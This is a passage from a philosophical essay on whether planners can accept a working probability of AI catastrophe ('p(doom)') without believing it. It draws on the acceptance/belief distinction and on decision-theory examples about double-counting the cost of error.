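# Accepting a working probability of AI catastrophe without believing it

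## What it means to accept a probability without believing it

"P(doom)" informally means a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The term reached the general news in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Critics objected that the estimate wasn't based on any measurement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Wright (2026) made much the same complaint in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*.

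Both critics treat a stated figure as a report of what the speaker believes, and a poor one. Sometimes it is. But Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given a figure of 10 to 20% and has also told CNN, as Scribner notes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". People still plan with such numbers. A foundation dividing its money between AI safety and malaria nets may need a figure, settle on 10%, and decline to defend it as an estimate. That figure may be a planning premise rather than a belief. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what such forecasts are for and lists small talk, attention, reputation and, finally, better decisions. A number used only to make better decisions might be a good one even if its user does not believe it.

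A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. To have a 50% credence that it will rain is to be 50% confident that it will rain (Lennertz 2025, *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*). A *considered credence* is one that its holder has weighed against the evidence and would defend as an estimate. To *accept* a claim is to use it as a premise for reasoning and action in a given context, whether or not one believes it. The *context* is the decision or group of decisions for which one accepts the claim. For example, someone working out where a water balloon will land may accept Newton's laws of motion while believing that Einstein's theory, or some future theory, is the true one. A *working probability* is a probability that someone accepts for planning in a context and does not put forward as a considered credence.

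### Three notions of acceptance

Philosophers use the word "acceptance" in different senses. Robert Stalnaker's, from 1984, is the widest. Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes his definition, on which to accept a proposition is to treat it as true in one way or another, ignoring for the moment the possibility that it is false. Believing counts as accepting, as do presupposing, postulating, assuming and supposing. Shah and Velleman use the word similarly broadly in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005). For them, believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding a claim as true, and the philosophical task is to explain how belief differs from the others.

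L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defines acceptance more narrowly, as having a policy of including a claim among one's premises when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Belief, for him, is a disposition to *feel* that the claim is true when one attends to the matter. His example is a lawyer who accepts, for professional purposes, that a client is not guilty, but does not believe it. The lawyer builds the defence on the client's innocence, and someone who followed only the reasoning in court could not tell that the lawyer did not believe in it. Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, points out that a person who accepts a claim in Cohen's sense makes a commitment about future conduct, which feelings do not involve.

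The notion of acceptance that best fits planning comes from Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*. Bratman describes a person deliberating against a background of things taken for granted. By default, this background consists of the person's beliefs, but for a particular practical purpose the person can add claims they do not believe and set aside claims they do. In that context, the person accepts whatever is in the adjusted background. The same person may, on the same day and with the same evidence, accept a claim for one decision and refuse to accept it for another. Bratman denies that this is pretence, because the person reasons from the claim and does not merely behave like someone who believes it.

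On Stalnaker's definition, belief entails acceptance, because believing a claim is one way of treating it as true. Paglieri attributes this view to Pascal Engel and K. Brad Wray, and the view that each attitude can occur without the other to Cohen, Bratman and Raimo Tuomela. The case for independence rests on beliefs that people decline to act on. For example, a juror who has heard inadmissible testimony may believe the defendant is guilty, yet have a duty to leave that testimony, and the belief that rests on it, out of the verdict. Part of this dispute is verbal. The juror surely treats the defendant's guilt as a fact in some context, perhaps when deciding whether to walk home alone, and that is enough for acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, though not for acceptance in the jury room. Most of the disagreement disappears once the context is specified. The independent reading is the useful one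 for AI risk, where a planner whose considered credence in catastrophe is 2% may draw up a budget that doesn't use that figure.

Philosophers also disagree about how much endorsement acceptance requires, and this disagreement matters more for working probabilities. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, mostly follows Cohen but holds that to accept a claim is to regard it as true. He imagines the captain of a football defence who thinks the opposing quarterback will most likely call a run into the middle of the line. The captain may accept that this is the play, without feeling sure of it, and line up the defence accordingly. Or he may adopt it as a working hypothesis, to have something to act on, and take no stand on whether it is true. Only the first is acceptance in Alston's sense. By that standard, many planning figures for AI catastrophe are only working hypotheses. The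 philosopher Crispin Wright holds that one cannot rationally accept what one disbelieves. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, thinks the Newton case shows otherwise. This seems right for the purposes of action, since the person with the water balloon disbelieves the theory but is sensible to use it. On Bratman's looser usage, a planner can accept 10% while doubting it, or even while being fairly sure that it is wrong.

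### The marks that separate them

Bratman lists four differences between belief and acceptance.

A belief is supposed to be true, so only evidence should affect it. Acceptance can also depend on practical considerations. Bratman sorts these into five kinds, including the need to simplify one's reasoning and the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, a grant deadline can be a good reason to accept a working probability of AI catastrophe by Friday, even though it is not evidence about AI.

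We can also choose, within limits, what to accept. Alston remarks that he cannot decide to believe that the Blue Jays will win the pennant, and that he would not know how to make himself believe, right away, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts. He could easily decide to make plans as if either were true. But the football captain in his example could not accept that the quarterback will take the ball and run in the wrong direction. Lennertz similarly doubts that anyone can accept that gravity does not apply to them, because although people can imagine this, nobody could actually reason and act on such a premise, as acceptance requires.

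Third, belief is stable across contexts, but acceptance need not be. Someone can reasonably take a bridge's safety for granted when planning a drive and refuse to do so when inspecting it, but it would be odd to believe at the office that the bridge is safe and disbelieve it at home, with no change in the evidence. In *Acceptance without Belief*, Mosterín (2002) argues that belief and acceptance are dispositions to behave in the same way, and that they differ only in that belief is involuntary and independent of context, while acceptance is voluntary and depends on context.

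The last difference concerns consistency. A person should be able to combine their beliefs into a single consistent view of the world, an ideal philosophers call agglomeration. This ideal doesn't apply to what a person accepts in different contexts. Within one context, however, the demands are strict. Cohen thinks they are stricter than those on belief, because people who accept some premises thereby accept whatever they can see follows from them, but often fail to believe the consequences of their beliefs. So a planner who accepts a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe when drawing up a budget must, in that budget, accept a 90% probability that there will be none, and at least a 10% probability for any wider class of disasters that includes it. The planner need not use these figures when discussing whether to have children.

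Bratman's best-known example shows all four marks at once. Someone planning a major construction project that starts next month has to decide whether to do it all at once or in two separate parts, because there may not be enough money for the whole project. Each subcontractor (the carpenter, the plumber and so on) can so far give only a range for the cost. To be cautious, the planner takes it for granted that every subcontractor's cost will be at the top of the range, and on that basis works out whether there is enough money to do everything at once. Bratman says the planner would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to whoever guesses closest.

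Suppose the carpenter's range is $20,000 to $30,000, the plumber's is $10,000 to $16,000, the electrician's is $8,000 to $14,000, and the planner has $55,000 in the bank. The tops of the ranges add up to $60,000, which is more than the planner has, so the planner splits the project into two stages. The midpoints add up to $49,000, and a sensible person would bet on a total near that figure. If each subcontractor has a one in ten chance of reaching the top of the range, and their costs are independent, all three will do so in one project in a thousand. The planner therefore accepts for the budget that the project will cost $60,000, while regarding that as almost certainly false. This isn't inconsistent, even though the budget and the bet rest on the same evidence. The planner chose the budget figure because running out of money halfway through a building is much worse than building in two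 stages, and could decide to drop it tomorrow.

Paglieri thinks the planner's beliefs and desires are enough to explain the decision to split the project, without an additional attitude called acceptance. The planner believes that the costs probably won't reach the top of the range but might, and that serious financial trouble would follow if they rose too far. The planner also wants to avoid that trouble. Similarly, a person who clutches a bag tightly in a rough part of town need not accept that every passer-by is a thief; it is enough to think that one of them might be. Paglieri would keep the word "acceptance", if at all, as shorthand for some such combination of beliefs and goals, and doubts that even the shorthand is very useful.

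This is a strong argument against treating acceptance as a basic ingredient of the mind. The beliefs and desires that Paglieri lists do explain why a careful person would plan this way. But what they explain is why the planner uses $60,000 as a premise, and the planner still doesn't believe that figure. We can therefore distinguish the total a person plans with from the total they would bet on, without deciding whether acceptance is a mental state in its own right or a structure built out of other states. The distinction between a working probability and a considered credence requires only this.

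### What it is to accept "10%"

The builder accepts flat statements, such as that the plumber will charge $16,000, but a p(doom) figure is harder to accept because it is a probability. Cohen holds that belief comes in degrees, from having an inkling to feeling certain, while acceptance is all-or-nothing because a person either adopts the policy of using a premise or does not. If so, nobody can accept to degree 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe. The planner could accept outright that it will, which is far more than the planner wants, or that it will not, which would leave nothing to plan for.

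One solution is to make the number part of what the planner accepts. On this *proposition reading*, the planner accepts, fully and without degrees, the proposition that the probability of catastrophe is 10%. This is consistent with Cohen's principle, and the premise works much like the plumber's bill. The planner can write it down, multiply the probability by a cost, and make it conditional on something else, as in "10% if the laboratories keep their present safeguards, and 20% if they drop them".

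The proposition reading requires one to say what the proposition is about. Lennertz, who in the 2025 paper defends the view that credences themselves are thoughts about probability, surveys the usual candidates, most of which are hard to apply to AI. The proposition cannot be about observed frequency, since there is no record of earlier civilisations that built such machines and either survived or did not. Planners do not know how to estimate an objective physical chance of catastrophe, if there is one. A proposition about the planner's own credence would describe the planner's mind when it should describe the world, and it would be false of anyone whose credence is not 10%. The remaining candidate is *evidential probability*, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Lennertz takes this notion for granted and concedes that one could reasonably ask how anybody comes to know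 such a thing, but it does give the sentence "the probability of catastrophe is 10%" a meaning on which it can be true or false.

On the alternative *as-if reading*, the planner decides as if their credence in catastrophe were 10%, without accepting a proposition about probability. The attitude is directed at the catastrophe itself and comes in degrees. Lennertz, in the 2022 paper, suggests calling this state an "okay". It stands to ordinary acceptance as credence stands to ordinary belief, and like acceptance it can vary with context and is partly up to the person. This contradicts Cohen, who denies that acceptance comes in degrees. Lennertz replies that Cohen and those who agree with him confused belief with credence. Credence comes in degrees but belief arguably does not, so the degrees of credence are no reason to deny that acceptance has them. Lennertz also describes an intermediate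 view, inspired by Sarah Moss, on which the planner accepts probabilistic content that is not a proposition, and declines to choose among the three.

For many decisions, the choice between the two readings hardly matters, because both lead to the same action. They differ in what a critic can object to. If a planning document states that "the probability of catastrophe is 10%", others may call that sentence false, however firmly the writer declines to vouch for it. Someone who only decides as if 10% confident has asserted nothing, so a critic can object only that the decisions are not the ones a person with that credence would make, or that deciding this way is foolish. The proposition reading also suits groups. Three committee members with credences of 1%, 5% and 40% can adopt the same sentence for one budget while keeping their own opinions. They could instead agree to decide as if they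 were 10% confident, but in practice they would record that agreement by writing down the sentence.

A person can accept a probability that she is sure is wrong, as in an example that Lennertz adapts from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of an enormous prime number, 2 to the power 82,589,933 minus 1, is 1 or 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that elementary arithmetic would settle which, so her evidence already makes the package's arrival either certain or impossible. But she has not done the arithmetic. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in rotation, and the exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the power ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package has arrived.) Amy will sensibly take an even bet on the delivery, and if she cares enough about the package she will phone a neighbour and ask for someone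 to fetch it. Yet she does not believe that the evidential probability is 50%, because she is sure that it is 0 or 100%. Lennertz concludes that she *accepts* that it is 50%, because that premise lets her decide what to do. A planner could similarly be convinced that a better understanding of the evidence would push the probability of AI catastrophe close to 0 or 100%, be unable to tell which, and be content to work with 10% in the meantime.

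Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is itself a credence, and one answer threatens the whole idea of a working probability. Philosophers have long defined credence by a person's readiness to bet and act. On that definition, Amy's acceptance is a credence of 50%, and a planner who acts on 10% has a credence of 10%, even if the planner claims not to believe it. Other philosophers regard credence as something more like an estimate of the truth, which allows a person to act on one number and estimate another. Ralph Wedgwood's term "practical credence", for the level of confidence on which an agent bases decisions, belongs to this second view. The behavioural definition works least well in the cases of interest here. The builder acts on $60,000 in the budget and on $49,000 in the bet, so no single disposition to act can be identified with the builder's opinion. The same is true of someone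 who uses 10% only when allocating grants. The builder's bet has no good counterpart for human extinction, however, because nobody could collect. The nearest equivalent is to ask what figure the planner would give if no decision depended on it.

### Guesses, suppositions, round numbers and acceptable risks

Guessing is one of several things that can look like accepting a probability. A guess is an attempt at the right answer by someone who lacks the evidence to be confident of it. When Hinton calls p(doom) estimates wild guesses, he means that the evidence for them is weak, not that they are premises for a plan. A guess may become a premise, as when Lennertz's game-show contestant, unsure whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, accepts that it is in order to try for the prize. But the best guess and the accepted premise can be different figures. In Bratman's example, the planner bets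 on the first and budgets with the second. "That is only a guess" is a sound objection to a figure presented as a considered credence, but it is less relevant to a working probability, because the user never claimed that the figure was the best estimate available.

To *suppose* that the probability is 10% is to ask what would follow if it were. The conclusion might be that if the probability is 10%, this precaution is worth its cost. Someone who accepts 10% drops the "if" and pays for the precaution. Philosophers use these terms differently. Stalnaker counts supposing as a kind of acceptance, and some philosophers use "supposition" for the attitude Bratman describes, though Bratman himself insists that acceptance in a context is more than mere supposition. For example, an analyst who runs the same budget at 1%, 10% and 50% is supposing each figure in turn. If a foundation then spends its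 money according to the 10% budget, it has accepted that figure.

A *rounded credence* is a borderline case. Lennertz imagines someone whose weather models leave them between 51.073% and 54.924% confident of rain, and who has to decide whether to carry a heavy umbrella on a day's hike. It is easier to work with 50%, and the difference will not affect the decision. Since 50% lies outside the range, this person is using a premise that does not match their opinion, and Lennertz counts it as acceptance. The acceptance is very modest, though, because the round number approximates the credence and should change when the credence does. If the models change and confidence in rain falls to 20%, convenience does not justify continuing to use 50%. Similarly, a p(doom) of "about 10%" from someone whose considered credence lies between 8 and 12% is an ordinary report of opinion in round figures. The case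 is different when a speaker whose considered credence is nowhere near 10%, or who has none, uses 10% anyway for reasons other than rounding. Lennertz gives an example of this too, in which a partner refuses to help look for some lost keys unless the searcher grants a 25% chance that they are in the office, which the searcher thinks is 1 to 5% likely. If the help is worth having, it is reasonable to grant the 25% and search accordingly.

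Finally, "accept" has a different meaning when regulators speak of *acceptable risk*. A regulator who calls a one-in-a-million annual risk of death acceptable is prepared to permit it. That is a judgement about what people should have to put up with, and it relies on a separate estimate of the risk. A government might accept a 10% probability of AI catastrophe as a premise for its planning and, for that reason, refuse to accept the risk.

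## Whether a working number does anything a credence cannot

A planner can choose an action using only a credence in an AI catastrophe and the value of each action's outcome with and without the catastrophe. Under standard decision theory, the planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. A second probability has no role in this calculation. If the planner adopts one anyway, it either leads to the same action and makes no difference, or leads to an action that is worse by the planner's own estimate. This is the most serious objection to working probabilities, and it is decisive against some planners.

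Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) makes a similar objection about science. Richard Rudner had argued that scientists must make value judgements, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey replied that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate bearings is free of defects. It might be reasonable to use the bearings and reject the vaccine. But the vaccine could be for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. So no single verdict on the vaccine suits both the doctor and the vet. They can still use the same probability, because each can weigh it against how bad a mistake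 would be for their own patients. Picking the verdict that suits the most cautious user doesn't help, since it will be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

The same problem arises if a foundation raises its probability of AI catastrophe because extinction would be so terrible. The number then reflects both how likely the foundation thinks catastrophe is and how bad it thinks catastrophe would be, and an insurer or a pension fund cannot separate the two.

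### Counting the cost of error twice

Suppose a planner's credence in a catastrophe is 5%, the catastrophe would cost 100, and a precaution costing 10 would certainly prevent it.

| | Cost if no catastrophe is coming | Cost if one is coming | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do without it | 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 |

At 5%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 5 and costs 10, so it is not worth buying. Suppose the planner instead accepts 20% to be on the safe side, reasoning that failing to prevent a real catastrophe is much worse than wasting money on a precaution. The expected loss rises to 20, so the planner buys the precaution.

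But the table already included the planner's reason for raising the number. Buying the precaution needlessly wastes 10. Going without it when it is needed costs 100 instead of 10, a difference of 90. The second mistake is therefore nine times as bad as the first, but only one-nineteenth as likely. Raising the probability from 5% to 20% has the same effect as keeping it at 5% and raising the loss from 100 to 400. If the planner thinks the loss is 400, perhaps because the original estimate left out future generations, the planner should correct the loss figure.

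The raised number changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 5 and 20. If it costs less than 5, the planner should buy it at either probability, and if it costs more than 20, the planner shouldn't buy it at either. Between those prices, using the raised number means paying more than the precaution is worth. Someone who faced a hundred independent risks like this one and used 20% throughout would spend 10 on each, or 1,000 in total, to prevent about five catastrophes that together would have cost 500.

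Jeffrey has a related complaint about the *minimax* rule, on which one chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the rule for cases where the experimenter has no prior probabilities. He also showed that, under weak conditions, following it amounts to maximising expected value with the least favourable probabilities. Jeffrey objects that this credits nature with great sensitivity to human likes and dislikes. Someone who raises the probability of an event because it would be dreadful makes the same mistake. Jeffrey concedes that a person would sometimes do well to act with the greatest possible caution, but says we lack an account of when.

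### Paglieri's reduction, tested on the builder

The argument so far has been about what a planner should do, but Paglieri argues against acceptance as a way of explaining what people actually do. He applies his argument to several of Bratman's examples besides the builder. In one, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime on strong evidence. The man takes his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but would not do so on the jury. Paglieri says that the man's opinion about the crime can be the same in both settings and only his motives differ, since he wants to be loyal at dinner and to reach a true verdict in court.

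In another example, a soldier doubts that he will survive the day but plans his tour of the battlefield as if he will. Paglieri explains this by the soldier's sense of duty and his refusal to give in to despair. A simpler explanation, from decision theory, is that the choice between two afternoon routes matters only if the soldier is alive to walk one of them, so he can compare them on the assumption that he will be, whatever his chance of survival. That chance would matter if he were deciding whether to spend the morning planning or writing letters.

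The builder is a better test, because we can put numbers on the case. The beliefs and desires that Paglieri attributes to the builder make the decision to split the project understandable, but they don't show that it is right, since someone who shared them might sensibly take the risk. To judge whether it is right, we need to know how likely the money is to run out and how bad that would be.

If each subcontractor's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the costs are independent, the total has about a 6% chance of exceeding the $55,000 in the bank. If splitting the project would add $2,000 to the bill, the better choice depends on what running out of money halfway would cost the builder. If it would cost $50,000, the expected loss from doing everything at once is about $2,900, so the builder should split the project. If it would cost only $20,000, the expected loss is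 about $1,200, so the builder should do everything at once. A builder who budgets for the worst case of $60,000 would split the project either way. Credences and costs therefore show when the builder's decision to split is sensible, which is a considerable success for the reduction.

However, the builder had only ranges, and I had to assume the probabilities within them.

The builder's own method needed only addition. Simplifying one's reasoning is the first of Bratman's five kinds of practical reason for accepting something, and the one Paglieri does not try to reduce. He sets it aside because Bratman admits that such cases don't conclusively show that acceptance differs from belief. But they may still show that an accepted figure is useful, whatever mental state lies behind it.

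The builder also doesn't count the harm of an error twice. The builder's test compares the total bill with a bank balance and leaves out how bad it would be to run out of money. That harm affects the decision only through the use of the top of each range. In the example of the 5% catastrophe, by contrast, the calculation already included the loss of 100, so adjusting the probability to account for that loss would count it twice.

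Paglieri ends by readmitting acceptance as a disposition to act on a claim in certain circumstances. The builder, for example, is disposed to plan for the worst when bankruptcy threatens. A working probability, such as "when allocating grants, calculate with 10%", fits this pattern well. On this view, a claim that someone endorses under all conditions is a belief. A person who uses 10% for budgets, bets and private decisions would therefore have a credence of 10%, even if they call it a working number.

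### What the planner may lack

The objection assumes that the planner has a definite credence. In an example from Adam Elga that Lennertz discusses, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact number seems right for how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Philosophers call such a state an imprecise credence and often represent it by a *credal set*, a set of probability functions that together give a range of values for the claim. Many people's opinions about AI catastrophe are probably imprecise in this way.

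An imprecise credence can still settle a decision. Lennertz describes someone who is 10 to 80% confident of rain and is wearing a $3,000 suede coat. Taking an umbrella is the better choice at every probability in that range, so they don't need to pick one. In the catastrophe example, the precaution is worth its cost if the probability is above 10%. A planner whose range is 1 to 4% should not buy it, and one whose range is 15 to 40% should. But if the range is 1 to 20%, the planner's credence and the costs don't settle the decision, and the planner can settle it by accepting a number within the range.

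A single accepted number can also keep several decisions consistent. Elga describes two bets, offered in quick succession. Bet A pays $15 if it doesn't rain tomorrow and loses $10 if it does. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose probability of rain is a range from 10 to 80% could refuse A because rain might be 80% likely, and then refuse B because it might be only 10% likely. No single probability justifies both refusals, since the first requires a probability of at least 60% and the second at most 40%. Working from one number would similarly prevent a foundation from rejecting a safety project because catastrophe may be very unlikely, and then rejecting a fifty-year endowment because catastrophe may be very likely.

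Lennertz holds that it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside the range, so a planner with a credence of exactly 5% can't use this reply to justify working with 20%. The range also gives a planner no basis for choosing one number inside it over another. Some philosophers propose decision rules for imprecise credences that would make an accepted number unnecessary.

One of Sarah Moss's examples seems to require a number outside the credal set. Your evidence makes it either 1% or 99% likely that your team won last night, but you can't tell which. You will get $100 for guessing the result correctly, and for $20 you can phone a friend who knows it. Whether you use 1% or 99%, a guess is worth $99 and phoning leaves you with $80, so you should guess. Yet phoning seems sensible. Lennertz suggests accepting 50%, which makes a guess worth only $50. A defender of plain credences can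 reply that anyone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely already has a credence of 50%, by averaging. That seems right, and it means that accepting a number helps only someone who cannot judge how likely each possibility is. Such a person might face the same problem when deciding whether to fund research into which of two opposed camps is right about AI.

Another reply is that a finite reasoner cannot include every uncertainty in every calculation. Five possible dates for the arrival of a dangerous system, four degrees of success for the safeguards and five kinds of disaster give 100 combinations, each of which needs a probability and a loss for every option. One accepted figure can replace most of this. Lennertz gives a smaller example. Zelda is calculating a restaurant tip by her own elaborate principles. She keeps getting either $45 or $55, and her parking meter is running out.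 She accepts $50, which she believes is wrong, and tells each of the five diners to pay $10.

Zelda's shortcut is reasonable partly because she knows how large her error can be. The tip is off by $5 either way, or a dollar per person. A planner who replaces a detailed model with one number needs a similar reason to think the full calculation would lead to much the same decision. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer a high number to a low one. It can justify rounding a credence of 5.3% to 5%, but not raising it to 20%, since 20% is no easier to multiply by than 5%.

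A group may have no single credence to combine with the costs. The three committee members from earlier have credences of 1%, 5% and 40%. If they voted on the same precaution, they would reject it by two to one. If they averaged their credences, they would get just over 15% and buy it. They have to agree on a procedure before they can use their credences to decide, and the figure it produces may not match any member's credence. But the need for a procedure does not justify raising the average further to account for the size of the loss.

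The remaining reply concerns decision rules that ignore the cost of error. Suppose an agency funds a precaution whenever the probability of the hazard exceeds 10%, a threshold it chose for hazards that cost 100 and precautions that cost 10. An official considers a hazard with a probability of 5% and a loss of 300. The precaution is worth funding because it would prevent an expected loss of 15 at a cost of 10, but the rule rejects it. The official can get the right result by entering 15%, which triples the credence to account for a loss three times the one the rule assumes.

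This is the best case for a number that deliberately departs from a credence, but it is narrow. For a hazard with a loss of 100, the official should still enter 5%, because the threshold already accounts for a loss of that size. If a colleague finds the 15% in the files and multiplies it by 300, the result is 45, and the agency has counted the size of the loss twice after all. Getting the rule changed would be better, if the official can do it.

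### Wedgwood's two kinds of credence

Wedgwood's *Outright Belief* gives the most developed argument that one person needs two sets of probabilities. It begins with a puzzle about belief. Someone who believes that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan reasons as if this were certain. But they are less confident of it than that 1 + 1 = 2, so they are not certain of it. This looks incoherent. Suppose you believe a claim, are 90% confident of it, and know that if it is true, a second claim is 99% likely. If you treat the first claim as certain, you should be 99% confident of the second. If you keep your doubts in view, the first claim accounts for only 89.1 percentage points of your confidence in the second.

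Wedgwood's solution is that people have two kinds of credence. A *theoretical credence* reflects how much justification a person has for a claim. A *practical credence* guides action and can differ from one decision to another. For most purposes, Wedgwood treats it as certain that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, but he would not if offered a bet that paid $1 if he was right and led to his death by torture if he was wrong.

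He argues that finite agents cannot be rational without both kinds of credence. To calculate an option's expected value, one needs a list of possible states of the world, each detailed enough to fix how good every option would be, and one must be certain that exactly one of them obtains. But nobody can list them all. Someone choosing between the bus and the train from London to Oxford may consider only light traffic, in which the bus takes an hour and a half, and heavy traffic, in which it takes at least two hours. The traveller ignores the possibility that the bus will crash or that terrorists will hijack it, and so gives a practical credence of 1 to the claim that one of the two listed outcomes will happen, although the evidence does not make this certain.

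The traveller also needs a way to tell when it is no longer safe to ignore the neglected possibilities. Practical credences cannot provide this, because they treat those possibilities as ruled out. So the traveller must also keep theoretical credences, which record how well justified the claim really is. The argument depends on a decision theory that uses states of this kind. Wedgwood acknowledges that the evidential decision theory Jeffrey later developed does without them, and assumes that theory is false.

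Wedgwood argues for treating some claims as certain, and it takes a further step to get from there to a figure such as 10%. One way is to leave out some possibilities and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a planner's theoretical credences are 5% for catastrophe, 85% for no loss, and 10% for everything in between. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner considers only the first two and scales them up to total 100%, which raises the probability of catastrophe to 5.6%. Wedgwood's argument can therefore support a practical figure that differs from the theoretical one, but the difference here is small. To get from 5% to 20% this way, the planner would have to ignore possibilities with a combined credence of 75%.

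Wedgwood also proposes a general rule for setting practical credences, which at first seems more promising. A credence is worse the further it is from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The practical situation determines how steeply the penalty rises with distance, and a rational agent chooses the practical credences with the lowest expected penalty, judged by their theoretical credences. If the penalty is the distance raised to the power *n*, with *n* greater than 1, a theoretical credence *p* leads to a practical credence *x* such that

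*x* / (1 − *x*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/(*n* − 1)).

When *n* is 2, the two credences are equal. A theoretical credence of 5% gives a practical credence of about 19% when *n* is 3, and less than one in a trillion when *n* is 1.1.

The 19% is close to the 20% that the planner accepted in the double-counting example, but it does not show that the planner was right to accept it. Wedgwood doubts that any situation calls for a penalty like the cubic one. He thinks that most call for penalties like the one with a power of 1.1, under which the planner would ignore the catastrophe altogether. The cubic penalty also pulls every credence towards 50%, so it would lower a 95% credence in catastrophe to 81%, which reflects reluctance to commit oneself rather than care to avoid disasters. Anyone who multiplies 19% by a loss of 100 will still pay 10 for a precaution that is worth 5 by their theoretical credence.

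Wedgwood would not count every working probability as a practical credence either. He requires practical credences to aim at the truth, and he lets practical considerations affect only the balance between believing what is true and not believing what is false. When a householder budgets at least $25,000 for roof repairs that will almost certainly cost less, Wedgwood classes this as acceptance in Bratman's sense, not as belief of any kind. A probability that a planner adopts to meet a deadline or satisfy a committee is also acceptance. The argument does show, if it works, that a person can reason with one level of confidence and keep another on record without being incoherent.

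### Whether the stakes change belief itself

Alternatively, a person may have only one number, which changes with the stakes. In *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief*, Armendt asks whether a person's belief can be stronger in one context than in another when the underlying state of mind and the evidence are the same. He imagines a philosopher who tells a student where an example appears in a paper by Frank Ramsey, but hesitates when asked the same question soon afterwards in a radio quiz with a valuable prize. The belief may have weakened, but the prize might instead have made the philosopher pay more attention or act more cautiously. Armendt warns against mistaking these effects for a change in belief.

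Armendt compares two accounts of imprecise belief, in which a person holds a range of probabilities. In the economist Robert Nau's account, the range widens as the stakes rise. Armendt gives the example of a person whose betting shows a range of 50 to 60% when $20 is at stake and 40 to 75% when $100 is. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that a rational person's belief stays the same, because it responds only to evidence. To reach a decision, the person narrows the range and acts on a substitute that is not, strictly speaking, what they believe. Joyce's account leaves room for working probabilities. Nau's could make them more necessary, since a range that widens with the stakes may be too wide to guide decisions about extinction.

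On some theories, the stakes affect whether someone believes a claim but not their credence in it. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe one in which believing a claim means having a credence above a threshold that varies with practical factors. A planner with a 95% credence that there will be no catastrophe might then count as believing this while choosing a holiday but not while writing safety rules. The credence is 95% in both cases, so the theory doesn't support a working number that differs from it.

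Gao, in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, defends the stronger claim that credences themselves should respond to the stakes. Psychological studies suggest that they do: people become less confident when a mistake would have serious consequences, and more confident when they need to settle a question quickly. In Gao's example, you are buying a salmon sandwich for a friend. After tasting a sample, you are 80% confident that it contains no peanuts. If your friend is seriously allergic to peanuts, your confidence falls to 70%, and you check. Gao thinks this is a good way for people with limited time and attention to form opinions, even if an ideal reasoner would do otherwise. But at 80% you already have a one in five chance of giving your friend peanuts, which is reason enough to read the label. The fall to 70% doesn't strengthen the case for checking, though it may well prompt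 a distracted shopper to check.

Gao acknowledges that shifting credences can cost money. Suppose Hannah has a credence of 80% in a claim and pays $4 for a ticket that returns $5 if it is true. Then someone offers her a much larger bet, the stakes make her nervous, and her credence falls to 60%. She now pays $2 for a ticket that returns $5 if the claim is false. She has spent $6 and will get back $5 whether or not the claim is true. Gao replies that people seldom meet a bookmaker who knows enough to exploit them like this. People may also overestimate the risk of a plane crash and pay $10 for flight insurance, but Gao considers such losses small and worth the peace of mind.

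Gao responds to the suggestion that we should leave the stakes to decision theory by arguing that the theory is too demanding for everyday use. This is a fair defence of the shopper. It does not help an organisation that is dealing with sums much larger than $10, has already written down the loss and the price of the precaution, and only has to multiply the loss by its probability.

If credences do shift with the stakes, a planner whose credence moves from 5% to 20% still counts the cost of error twice. The double counting is harder to notice than it would be if the planner had merely accepted 20%, because there is no longer a 5% to compare with. Some apparent shifts in belief may really be shifts in acceptance, though. Lynch's *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* discusses a theory on which the evidence people require before believing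 something depends on the expected costs of error, and argues that the theory probably describes what people accept, not what they believe.

### When the objection succeeds

The objection succeeds against a planner who meets four conditions. The planner's credence, even if imprecise, falls clearly on one side of the probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. The planner has time to do the calculation. Nobody with a different credence shares the decision. The planner's decision method already takes the size of the loss into account. Such a planner should use the credence, and a working probability will either make no difference or do harm.

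A working probability may be useful if one of these conditions fails, but the planner should be able to say which one. Two good answers are "My estimate ran from 1 to 20%, and I needed one figure to budget with" and "The form has no box for the size of the loss". "Extinction would be terrible" is a poor answer if the planner has already entered extinction as the loss.

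## Good and bad reasons for adopting a working number

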